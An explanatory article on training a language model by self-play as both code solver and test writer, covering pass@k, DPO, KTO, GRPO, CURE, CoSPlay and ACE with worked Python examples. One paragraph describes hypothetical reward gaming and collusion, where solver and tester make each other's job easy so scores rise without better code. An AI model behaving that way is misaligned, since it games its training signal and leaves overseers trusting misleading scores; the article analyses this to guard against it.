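# Self-play between a code solver and a test adversary in one language model

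## Programs, tests and the training signals they give

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Much of its training text is source code, so it can continue a problem statement with a program that tries to solve the problem. Self-play for code trains such a model further on its own output. The same model alternates between writing programs for a stated problem and writing tests meant to break those programs. A computer runs the programs on the tests, and the results determine which outputs the next round of training makes more likely. The main attraction is lower cost, since nobody has to read the programs or write reference solutions by hand.

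In the first job, the model is the *solver*. The second job has two versions. An *adversary* writes only inputs, which are meant to make programs fail. A *verifier* writes an input and the output it expects. *Tester* is the term for both.

### A small example

Take a problem simple enough to check by eye: given a list of numbers and a number n, count the items that are at most n. A language model picks each next piece of text at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same request made several times yields several different programs. These are the *candidate programs*. Here are three, in Python:

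```python
def count_a(items, n):
    return sum(1 for x in items if x <= n)

def count_b(items, n):
    return sum(1 for x in items if x < n)

def count_c(items, n):
    items = sorted(items)
    i = 0
    while items[i] <= n:
        i += 1
    return i
```

Program A is correct. Program B counts only the items less than n, so it misses any equal to n. Program C sorts the list and goes through it until it reaches an item greater than n. If the list has no such item, C tries to read past the end and crashes with a Python error.

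A test input for this problem is a list and a value of n, such as [3, 8, 5] with n = 5. The expected output is 2, because only 3 and 5 qualify. Programs A and C return 2, and B returns 1. On [3, 5] with n = 7, A and B return 2 and C crashes. A program's *execution outcome* can be an output that matches the expected one, an output that doesn't, a crash or a timeout. A timeout means the machine had to stop a program that was still running. This would happen to program C without the line `i += 1`, because it would compare the same item with n forever. Nobody has vetted the generated code, so it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a harmful program away from the rest of the system.

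With a one for success and a zero for failure, the outcomes form an *execution table*:

| Program | [3, 8, 4], n = 5, expected 2 | [3, 8, 5], n = 5, expected 2 | [3, 5], n = 7, expected 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first test is correct but doesn't help tell these programs apart. The other two are *discriminating tests*, which some candidates pass and others fail.

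### Ground-truth tests and pass@k

Someone has to decide what the correct output of a test is. *Ground-truth tests* come with the problem, and their expected outputs count as correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for judging generated programs by such tests instead of by their resemblance to a reference solution. Many differently written programs do the same thing, and wrong programs in their data often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct if it passes every test for its problem.

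The usual score on such a benchmark is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues draw N programs for each problem, with N at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and average the following quantity over all problems:

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the probability that k programs chosen at random all fail. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating each draw as an independent 30% chance gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, but the paper shows that this method is biased.

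OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred samples each. Later models score far higher on both measures. The hundred-sample figure assumes that someone has tests to identify a working program. A user without tests cannot choose a program this way, so *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had the same model write tests as well, and used agreement between programs and tests to choose one program. With a later Codex model, this raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8% without further training.

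A pass rate also depends on how thorough the tests are. HumanEval+ extends the benchmark with roughly 764 more tests per problem, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that this substantially reduces the number of wrong programs that pass. Program B would have passed any test suite in which no list contained an item equal to n.

Good tests are scarce because each one needs a correct answer, and the valuable ones also need somebody to think of a case the programmer overlooked. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical supply at three to five tests per problem, too few to separate a correct program from one that handles only common inputs. The supply varies by dataset, however. *CodeT* (Chen and colleagues) reports an average of 3.1 tests per problem in MBPP, a collection of simple crowd-sourced Python problems, but 203.7 in CodeContests,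 which draws on programming competitions. A harder problem is that a fixed suite stays the same while the model improves. Wang and colleagues point out that tests that are too easy reward flawed code, while tests that are too strict give a nearly correct program the same zero as a hopeless one. Both weaken the training signal. The main argument for training a tester alongside the solver is that it might keep the tests at a useful difficulty.

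### Four ways to learn from the results

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that its behaviour depends on. This field commonly uses four methods to turn the completed execution table into these adjustments, and they differ mainly in the kind of example they need.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** needs only good examples. The trainer collects outputs worth imitating and adjusts the model to predict their text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For the solver, the trainer could keep program A and discard B and C. The model then writes more programs like A, but it learns nothing directly from the two failures.

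**Direct preference optimization (DPO)**, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs pairs of answers to the same request, with one answer preferred to the other. A and B would make such a pair. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the model so that the new version does not drift too far. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. Older methods first trained a separate model to score answers, then trained the language model to get high scores. DPO doesn't need the scoring model. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for human preferences and tested it on tasks such as summarization and dialogue. In a code loop, the preferences come from the execution table instead of from people.

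**Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO)** trains on single outputs, each labelled desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses from a reference point. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets the reference point at the model's average departure from its frozen copy. Training pushes desirable outputs above that point and undesirable ones below it, and the further an output has already moved, the less another step in the same direction counts. The two labels need not be equally common. Ethayarajh and colleagues matched DPO's performance with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. This helps when training a tester, because a batch of generated tests may contain many that every program passes and only a few that distinguish between programs.

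**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** is a form of reinforcement learning, in which each output earns a numerical reward and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. To judge whether a reward is high, older methods commonly train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same request, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the result as the value of an answer relative to its peers. If two of eight programs pass and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program scores about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the group provides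 no information about which answer was better. GRPO is best known from the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called "quite influential".

None of these methods can correct a wrong entry in the table. If the only test is [3, 8, 4] with n = 5, program B counts as a success, and SFT will train the model to write B as readily as A. Training with more computing power would only reinforce this mistake.

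### Self-play in board games and in code

Self-play, in which a system improves by playing against itself, has had its best-known successes in board games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and was given only the rules of each game. One neural network, combined with a search through possible continuations, chose the moves for both sides. The rules scored the final position of each game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusted the network to predict this score better and to favour the moves that the search had preferred. Within 24 hours AlphaZero was playing chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level, and it lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish, a champion chess program.

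Self-play in board games has two features that matter for code. The network plays against itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is, and the games stay instructive as it improves. Neither side can change the rules, so whether a position is checkmate doesn't depend on how the network judges it. The rules also determine what the network learns. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, even though the same algorithm can master both games.

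Code has the first feature but only part of the second. The output of a run is certain, since program B returns 1 every time it is given [3, 8, 5] and n = 5. But the run doesn't show that it should have returned 2. The correct answer comes from the words "at most n" in the problem statement, which play no part in the run.

If an adversary supplies the input without an expected output, the machine can check only whether the program ended normally. Program B did, so it scores 1 even though its answer is wrong. If a verifier supplies the input and miscounts, writing 3 as the expected output, all three programs fail, including the correct one, because the scoring now depends on a player's mistake. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Solve and Verify* that when a program and a test disagree, it is often unclear which is wrong.

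The loop's *answer key* is whatever supplies the output that counts as correct. It may be a set of ground-truth tests, a trusted program, or the model's own guess. Running a program is deterministic, but its correctness can be checked only for the cases its answer key covers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) blurs this distinction by grouping programming with mathematics as a field where evaluation is deterministic. It also argues, plausibly, that progress in self-play depends largely on how far its tasks can be verified. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) addresses the difficulty more directly, treating verification as a central challenge for self-play without ground-truth answers. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) also identifies obtaining a reliable reward signal as a central obstacle, and uses formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets a mathematical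 specification.

Checking can be easier than solving, which gives some reason for optimism. Someone who can't program can still count the items in [3, 8, 5] that are at most 5. Likewise, a model may get the expected output right for a small input even when it can't yet write a program that handles every input. It takes experiments to find out how far this advantage extends to hard problems.

Researchers built on these ideas in CodeT (2022) and *DSTC* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Sol-Ver, by Lin and colleagues, and CURE, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*), followed in 2025. Two more systems appeared in 2026. *ACE*, by Huang, Yu and Wei, uses a single model that alternates between solver and adversary, while Code-A1 uses a separate model for each role.

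Any such loop can go wrong without its scores showing it. Suppose that training rewarded the tester whenever the candidate programs passed. Both roles would then score well on easy lists such as [3, 8, 4], and program B would never have to change. This is *reward gaming*, a rise in the training score without improvement at the intended job. More specifically, it is *collusion*, because each role makes the other's job easy. Milder forms of *co-adaptation*, in which each role adjusts to the other's habits, may help or harm the code. The question for each of these systems is therefore when the contest between solver and tester produces better programs and when the two roles only adapt to each other.

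## What running a program reveals about its correctness

A training loop can count a program as successful by any of four criteria: it ends normally, its output matches one the model predicted, its output matches a ground-truth test, or a formal proof checker accepts it. The table compares these criteria using program B, which counts the items less than n although the problem asks for those at most n.

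| Success means that | It catches | It misses | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the program ends normally | crashes and timeouts | every wrong answer | always succeeds |
| the output matches the model's prediction | wrong answers, if the prediction is right | mistakes that the prediction shares | succeeds if the model misreads "at most" |
| the output matches a ground-truth test | wrong answers on the tested inputs | faults on all other inputs | succeeds until a list contains n |
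| a proof checker accepts the program | any departure from the specification | mistakes in the specification | fails if the specification is right |

### Ending normally

Program B cannot crash on a valid input. It goes through a finite list, compares each number with n and adds up the matches, and none of these steps can fail on numbers. Every run will therefore end normally, whichever valid input an adversary chooses. This doesn't show that B is correct, because a program that ignores its input and returns 0 would also end normally every time.

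Crashes are an attractive signal because they are easy to recognize. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) limited its study of 86,726 faulty programs to compilation and runtime errors, which, unlike wrong outputs, come with explicit diagnostic messages.

The share of failures missed by checking only whether a program ends normally varies from study to study. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) reports that 183 of GPT-4o's 199 failed solutions gave wrong answers, so this check would have caught only 8% of the failures. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, tested twelve newer models on problems that included NP-complete ones, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. On the NP-complete problems, crashes were the most common type of failure, at 44.1%, and nearly half of the crashes came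 from malformed or unfinished code.

Even a crash is evidence of a fault only if the input was legal. Program A is correct, but it crashes when the list contains a word, because Python cannot compare a word with a number. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, used coding agents to look for faults in programs that the contest site AtCoder had accepted. They dropped 1,094 suspected programs because every input that broke them violated the rules of the problem. They also left timeouts out of their count because they could not establish how slow a solution the problem setters had meant to allow.

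### Matching an expected output

Comparing outputs exposes program B as soon as a list contains n, but random testing may take many tries to produce such a list. Suppose a tester picks three items and n at random from the whole numbers 1 to 10. In 73% of cases (0.9³) no item equals n, and B gives the right answer. B passes ten such tests in a row about 4% of the time, or 97% of the time if the numbers run from 1 to 1,000. A tester that always puts n in the list exposes B in one test.

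Ground-truth tests leave gaps even when experts write them. Xie and colleagues gave a coding agent the problem statement and one accepted solution, and had it write up to 50 inputs per problem. The expected outputs came from agreement among eight accepted programs. These tests exposed faults in 589 (2.9%) of 20,375 accepted programs. Only 44 of those crashed, and the other 545 gave wrong answers. Tests from four more agents raised the total to 906 (4.4%).

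People wrote those programs, and the official suites were thorough. Model-written programs that have passed only a preliminary set of tests are much less reliable. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 40.2% of the solutions passed every test and another 19.0% passed the preliminary tests but failed others. So about a third of the programs that passed the preliminary tests were wrong.

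One remedy is to add tests. An extra test can never let in a wrong program that the old tests rejected, but it can reject a correct one. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the average share of incorrect solutions that passed every test from 8.27% to 2.11%, but they also lowered the pass rate of solutions known to be correct on 134 of 257 problems.

A model's predictions of expected outputs are far less dependable. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compares the predictions of two small models with the outputs of accepted programs, using only inputs on which all the accepted programs agreed. On one set of problems, the weaker model's predictions matched for 44% of inputs and the stronger model's for 59%. On a second set, the figures were 28% and 50%. The paper concludes that even the stronger model is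 wrong too often for its predictions to serve as a source of reward.

Agreement among programs can also mislead. Xie and colleagues withdrew 125 accusations, 123 of them about a single problem, after a larger group of accepted programs outvoted the original eight.

### What a proof adds

A program's specification is a precise statement of what it must do. A checked proof establishes that the program meets its specification on every input, including those nobody would have thought to test. For the counting problem, the specification might be that the result equals the number of items x with x ≤ n. Nobody can prove that program B meets this specification, because [3, 8, 5] with n = 5 is a counterexample.

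If the specification uses x < n instead, the checker will accept B, and nobody can prove A correct. A specification can also be too weak to rule out wrong programs. For example, A, B and a program that always returns 0 all satisfy "The result lies between 0 and the length of the list".

*From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) describes a model that wrote both a repair to a Java program and a formal specification for it, and got both wrong. The repaired program mishandled inputs such as "mb123", and the existing tests included no such input. A proof covers the inputs that tests miss, but it checks the program only against the specification, so somebody still has to get the specification right.

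### When many imperfect tests favour the right program

Many self-play loops have no specification and few ground-truth tests, but they can generate tests in bulk. Wang and colleagues, who built CURE to train one model as both solver and verifier, worked out when a large number of imperfect tests will rank a correct program above a wrong one. Each program's score is the number of tests it passes. The result depends on three probabilities:

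- p_u is the chance that a generated test is correct.
- p_01 is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- p_00 is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

Compare one correct program with one wrong program on a single test. If the test is correct, the correct program passes. The wrong program fails with probability 1 − p_01, which puts the correct program one point ahead. If the test is wrong, the correct program fails, because its output is right and the expected output isn't. (This assumes that each input has only one right answer.) The wrong program passes with probability p_00, which puts it one point ahead. In all other cases the two programs tie. The correct program's expected lead per test is therefore

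μ = p_u(1 − p_01) − (1 − p_u)p_00

If the tests are independent, the average lead approaches μ as the number of tests grows. The chance that the correct program scores higher then approaches 1 if μ is above zero and 0 if μ is below zero, in which case extra tests make selection worse.

If p_u = 0.6, p_01 = 0.4 and p_00 = 0.1, then μ = 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.32. If p_u = 0.4, p_01 = 0.6 and p_00 = 0.5, then μ = 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.14. The next table gives the chance of choosing the correct program in each case, with a coin toss to settle ties.

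| Number of tests | μ = 0.32 | μ = −0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 43% |
| 16 | 99% | about 20% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | about 2% |

Rearranging the formula shows that μ is positive when p_u, the share of tests that are correct, is greater than p_00 / (1 − p_01 + p_00). This threshold is 14% with the error rates of the first case and 56% with those of the second.

Most tests can be wrong without distorting the ranking, because a wrong test does harm only when a wrong program passes it. Suppose a verifier miscounts and writes 7 as the expected output for [3, 8, 5] with n = 5. Programs A and B both fail, so their ranking doesn't change. If it writes 1 instead, B passes despite being wrong, and A fails.

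CURE's reward for the tester is an estimate of μ, so it favours tests that are correct and that wrong programs fail. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues measured a p_01 of 36.5% and a p_00 of 9.1% with this reward, compared with 42.2% and 14.7% with a simpler reward for any test that all the correct programs passed. By the formula above, about 13% of tests must be correct with CURE's reward and about 20% with the simpler one.

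### How many tests are enough

Wang and colleagues also give a guarantee for a limited number of tests. If μ is positive, the chance that the correct program scores higher after m tests is at least

1 − exp(−μ²m/8)

For μ = 0.32, this expression reaches 95% at about 234 tests. With 16 tests, the number CURE generates per problem, it guarantees only 18%.

The guarantee is very loose. With the probabilities of the first case, a single test puts the correct program ahead 36% of the time, puts the wrong program ahead 4% of the time, and otherwise ends in a tie. Adding up the possible results gives a 94.4% probability that the correct program is strictly ahead after ten tests, 95.5% after eleven, and about 98% after 16.

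Part of the gap comes from a loose step in the proof, which uses Hoeffding's inequality. This inequality limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, given the range of each quantity. The lead from one test lies between −1 and +1, a range of 2, but the proof allows for a range of 4. With the correct range, the exponent becomes −μ²m/2 and 59 tests are enough. The inequality also has to hold for the most variable results possible within that range, but here 60% of the tests are ties, so the results vary less. The number 234 is therefore no guide to how many tests a loop should generate, and the sign of μ matters much more.

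### When the same mistake appears on both sides

These calculations all assume that each new test is an independent draw. A model that writes both the programs and the tests can easily break this assumption. Suppose it usually reads "at most n" as "less than n". It will write program B and also the test [3, 8, 5], n = 5, expected output 1, which B passes and A fails. Such shared misreadings raise p_00, and a hundred more tests based on the same misreading add a hundred points to the incorrect program's score.

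A positive average μ can hide problems on which μ is negative. If μ is 0.32 on four problems out of five and −0.14 on the fifth, the average is 0.23. But as the number of tests grows, the wrong program wins on the fifth problem almost every time, and accuracy levels off at 80%.

Experiments show that such dependence is common. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and had each model write tests for them. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and a reference program passed. The tests detected 25% of the faults when the model wrote them from the task description alone, and 14% when it wrote them after the faulty code in the same conversation. Neither the number of tests nor the share of code lines they ran explained the difference, so wrong expected outputs are the likely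 cause.

A verifier that never sees the program avoids this influence, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that two copies of one model still share training data and habits. It leaves open whether separate conversations are enough or whether the tester should be a different model.

Different models make some of the same mistakes too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently. In the new version, coding agents built on various models wrote the program in three programming languages. When 48 of the resulting programs were run on a million random inputs, at least two failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures traced back to difficult or ambiguous parts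 of the specification. Taking a majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Agreement between programs is therefore useful evidence of correctness, though weaker than it would be if their errors were independent.

### CoSPlay: choosing programs with self-written tests

*CoSPlay* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly examines how useful pass counts can be without ground-truth tests. One model writes both programs and tests, and the method uses the execution table to improve the two together. It does this while the model is solving a given problem, without changing the model's parameters.

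CoSPlay starts by asking the model for several ways to solve the problem and for the ways each might go wrong. From these ideas the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Half of the test inputs target the suspected weaknesses and half are ordinary valid inputs. For each input the model predicts the output four times, and CoSPlay keeps the test only if at least three predictions agree. Up to five rounds of revision follow, each with four steps:

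1. CoSPlay replaces programs that fail every test.
2. It finds the test that the fewest programs pass, ignoring tests that none pass, and has the model rewrite it. Such a test may share a mistake with the few programs that pass it.
3. It finds the test that the most programs pass, ignoring tests that all pass, and has the model repair the programs that fail it.
4. It replaces tests that every program passes or every program fails.

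At the end, CoSPlay picks the program that passes the most tests. If several tie, it runs them on new inputs without expected outputs and favours the largest group whose outputs agree. Hu and colleagues reason that correct programs all give the same answers, while wrong ones fail in different ways. Their proof bounds the chance that a wrong program matches any particular series of outputs when the inputs are random. But CoSPlay runs all the tied programs on the same inputs, so ten copies of one program, right or wrong, would always form one group.

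The analysis behind the pass counts uses the same three probabilities as CURE's theorem and gives the same threshold for p_u. It also shows that, in the first worked case, each test a program passes instead of failing multiplies the odds that the program is correct by about 3.9. In the second case, each such pass multiplies the odds by 0.57, so a program that passes more tests is less likely to be correct.

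Hu and colleagues add an easier condition to meet for the reverse task, judging tests by the programs that pass them. If wrong programs pass correct tests more often than they pass wrong tests, correct tests will collect more passes on average. Both worked cases satisfy this condition. Pass counts can therefore identify the better tests even when those tests would still rank the programs wrongly, which is a reason to clean up the tests before using them to rank programs.

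On four benchmarks with 1,345 problems in all, CoSPlay raised the accuracy of the program chosen by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 22.1% to 33.2%. The share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%. The version of this model that CURE had trained on 4,500 problems scored 32.9%, so selection at test time helped about as much as that training. But on a smaller sample of problems, CoSPlay generated about 682,000 tokens per problem with the 7B model, compared with about 630 for a single program.

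Generating more programs and tests did not produce the same gain. On that sample, the 7B model reached 26.5% when it wrote 16 programs and 16 tests and chose the program that passed the most tests. With 256 of each, it reached only 22.5%, about the same as submitting a single untested program. The 14B model improved from 36.8% to 40.3% with the same increase. This fits the idea that more tests help only when they are good enough, but the 7B model's scores rose and fell between 16 and 256, and Hu and colleagues did not report μ for either model. A larger pool also contains more wrong programs, and the correct program has to pass more tests than each of them, whereas the theorem compares it with only one.

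Tests can become more accurate but less useful for choosing a correct program. When Hu and colleagues stopped replacing tests that every program passed, the share of correct tests rose from 78.7% to 83.9%, but the accuracy of the chosen program fell from 36.7% to 34.3%. In the formula, a higher p_u helps little if p_01 rises with it.

Hu and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- **The model is too weak for the problems.** Too few of its first tests are correct, so passing more tests no longer indicates a better program. Absolute-Zero-7B, a model trained by self-play, fell from 11.3% to 10.0% on problems from the contest site Codeforces.
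- **The model is good enough and has room to improve.** Correct programs pass more tests, correct tests attract more passes, and revision helps. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct rose from 32.3% to 42.3% across the four benchmarks. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 39.3% to 50.0% on Codeforces.
- **The model has almost solved the problems already.** Replacements are no better on average than what they replace, so revision mostly adds noise. On LiveBench, an easier benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 slipped from 77.3% to 76.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 68.0% to 66.0%.

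The gains in the middle situation are large and appear in several models, so the evidence for it is strong. The evidence for the other two is weak, because each of these scores comes from three samples of 50 problems and the declines amount to two or three answers out of 150.

The explanation for the weak model is also incomplete. By the end of the process, 84.9% of Absolute-Zero-7B's tests on Codeforces were correct. At that accuracy, μ can be negative only if wrong programs pass more than about 82% of the correct tests. The final tests may therefore have been too easy rather than wrong. Only 6.8% of the model's final programs were correct, so it also had few good ones to choose from.

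## The solver-adversary loop, step by step

ACE trains a language model to write programs and to write inputs that make those programs crash. Huang and colleagues designed it to get around a limit on verifiers, which can write a correct test only if they can work out the expected output. This keeps their tests to fairly simple inputs. Once the solver handles those, nearly every program passes and the tests no longer separate good programs from bad ones. An adversary doesn't need the expected output, so it can try inputs that the model couldn't solve itself. In one example from the paper, a faulty program for a graph problem passed a verifier's test. The program relied on every cycle in the graph having a node leading into it from outside, and it crashed when the adversary supplied a graph with a cycle that had no such node.

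### Sixteen programs and sixteen inputs

Each round covers about 4,500 problems from CodeContests. For every problem, the model writes 16 programs as solver and 16 inputs as adversary, or roughly 72,000 of each per round. The full run has five rounds and needs only two graphics processors. Huang and colleagues tried the loop on two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (about four billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (about seven billion).

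Each role has a fixed prompt. The solver's prompt contains the problem and instructions to think first, then write a Python script that must read its input with `input()` and write its output with `print()`. The adversary's prompt contains the same problem but none of the candidate programs. In this role, the model must write a challenging input that follows the problem's format and separates correct code from buggy code. The prompt includes suggestions such as empty inputs, off-by-one errors, duplicates, overflow and very large inputs. The model has to reason about the mistakes a programmer might make on this problem before writing the input, then explain how the input exposes them.

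The adversary predicts the solver's mistakes from the problem alone, and execution results affect it only through training. It must also write out each input in full. A list of 100,000 numbers would take at least 100,000 tokens, so ACE will seldom catch a program that is too slow only on the largest inputs a problem allows.

### Filling in the table

ACE runs all 16 programs on the problem's ground-truth tests and on the adversary's inputs, and records the outcomes in one execution table. In the ground-truth columns, a one means that the output matched the expected output. In the adversary's columns, it means only that the program ended normally within the time and memory limits. Each program then gets a score:

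s = 0.6 r_GT + 0.4 r_adv

r_GT is the share of ground-truth tests that the program passed, and r_adv is the share of the adversary's inputs on which the program ended normally.

To see the scoring at work, take the counting problem again and add a fourth program to A, B and C:

```python
def count_d(items, n):
    if n >= max(items):
        return len(items)
    return sum(1 for x in items if x <= n)
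```

Program D is right for every non-empty list, but it crashes on an empty one because `max` has no items to compare. Suppose the problem comes with five ground-truth tests. Every list in them has an item greater than n, so C never crashes. One list has an item equal to n, so B fails once. The adversary supplies three inputs.

| Program | Ground-truth tests passed | [3, 8, 5], n = 5 | [3, 5], n = 7 | ["x", 4], n = 5 | r_adv | Score s |
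|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| C | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| D | 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Label for the adversary | | undesirable | desirable | discarded | | |

The input [3, 5] with n = 7 crashes only C, so ACE labels it desirable. The input [3, 8, 5] with n = 5 crashes none of the programs, so ACE labels it undesirable, even though B gives a wrong answer on it. The string in ["x", 4] crashes all four programs. ACE discards inputs that crash every program and leaves them out of r_adv, because they probably break the problem's rules.

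That rule doesn't catch every illegal input. Suppose the problem guarantees at least one item and the adversary tries an empty list, as its prompt suggests. A and B return 0 while C and D crash, so the empty list counts as desirable and the adversary is trained to generate more inputs like it. If the empty list is added to the two inputs that ACE kept, D ends normally on two of three and its score drops to 0.87. D now ranks below B, even though D is right on every legal input and B isn't. Huang and colleagues write that they discard inputs that violate the specification, but the only check they describe is the rule about inputs on which every program fails.

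The paper's pseudocode treats those inputs differently. It marks an input desirable if at least one program fails and at least one succeeds, and undesirable otherwise, so ["x", 4] would count against the adversary instead of being discarded. An input that breaks all 16 programs may be illegal, or it may expose a mistake that all 16 share. The adversary learns nothing from such inputs if they are discarded, but marking them undesirable teaches it to avoid both kinds, including the more valuable inputs that expose a shared mistake. The paper is also unclear about timeouts. It lists programs that never finish among the failures an adversary should cause, yet it discards inputs that exceed the resource limits.

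### Choosing programs for the solver

A program can enter the solver's training data only if its r_GT is at least 0.8 and its r_adv is at least 0.3. ACE keeps the highest-scoring programs that qualify, up to 12.5% of the candidates, or two out of 16. A round therefore yields at most about 9,000 programs. The solver then trains on them for two epochs of supervised fine-tuning. Problems with no qualifying program add no training data, so the solver gets no direct training on the ones it finds hardest.

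The low minimum for r_adv makes sense if some of the adversary's inputs are illegal, since a stricter rule would reject correct programs for failing on them. The minimum for r_GT lets an incorrect program qualify even if it fails a fifth of the ground-truth tests. A correct program will usually outrank it. But a program with r_GT = 0.8 that never crashes scores 0.88, and a correct program scores less than that if it ends normally on fewer than 70% of the adversary's inputs.

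Here too, the pseudocode differs from the text. It applies one minimum to the combined score instead of a separate minimum to each part, and the paper doesn't give the value of that minimum. A program that just meets both separate minimums scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. If 0.60 were the single minimum, a program that passed only a third of the ground-truth tests could qualify as long as it never crashed.

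### One backbone with two adapters

Huang and colleagues describe ACE as a single model that alternates between roles. More precisely, the two roles share the original model as a backbone, and each has its own *adapter*, a small set of added weights. The adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the backbone unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables to a large table of weights. ACE uses a width, or rank, of 64, so adapting a 4,000 by 4,000 table means training two tables of 4,000 by 64, or 512,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

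Separate adapters keep training in one role from disturbing the other, but they also keep the solver from directly inheriting what the adversary learns. If the adversary gets better at imagining edge cases, that skill is stored in weights the solver doesn't use, and it can affect the solver only by changing which programs ACE selects. The pseudocode again suggests a different design, with a single set of parameters updated first by fine-tuning and then by the adversary's training. In that design, training in one role could directly help or harm the other.

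### Training the adversary

After the solver's update, ACE trains the adversary by KTO on the labelled inputs. For a problem p and an input x, the starting quantity is

Δ(x) = log π(x | p) − log π_ref(x | p)

where π(x | p) is the probability that the current adversary writes x, and π_ref(x | p) is the probability under the frozen copy. Δ is zero when training starts and grows as x becomes more likely. ACE subtracts a penalty for length:

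Δ_LP(x) = Δ(x) − 0.001 ℓ(x)

where ℓ(x) is the number of tokens in x. The total loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = w_des × (average of L_des) + w_undes × (average of L_undes)

The averages run over the desirable and the undesirable inputs. Huang and colleagues give the two weights the same value and don't write out L_des and L_undes. In the standard form given by Ethayarajh and colleagues, with ACE's penalized quantity put in, they would be

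L_des = 1 − σ(β(Δ_LP − z₀))

L_undes = 1 − σ(β(z₀ − Δ_LP))

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, z₀ is the reference point, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. Training reduces the loss by making desirable inputs more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

In this form the length penalty does very little. An input's length is fixed by the time training reaches it, so the penalty can change the size of a training step but not its direction. For a 200-token input, the penalty subtracts 0.2 from Δ, which shrinks the first step by about 0.01% at Ethayarajh and colleagues' default β of 0.1. Later in training, the penalty can even have the opposite effect. A long desirable input has to become more likely than a short one before its loss levels off, so training keeps raising its probability for longer. Unless ACE's two losses differ from the standard ones,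 labeling long inputs undesirable would discourage them more effectively.

ACE's equal weighting of desirable and undesirable inputs is a more serious problem. Huang and colleagues chose KTO because they expected the two labels to be unevenly distributed, and the imbalance should grow as the solver improves. An input is labeled desirable if some programs crash on it and others don't. If each of 16 programs independently has a 5% chance of crashing on an input, there is a 56% chance that the input will be labeled desirable. If the crash rate falls to 1%, that chance falls to 15%. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO generally works best when the total weight of the desirable examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. To reach that range when only 15% of inputs are desirable, each desirable input would need roughly six to nine times the weight of an undesirable one.

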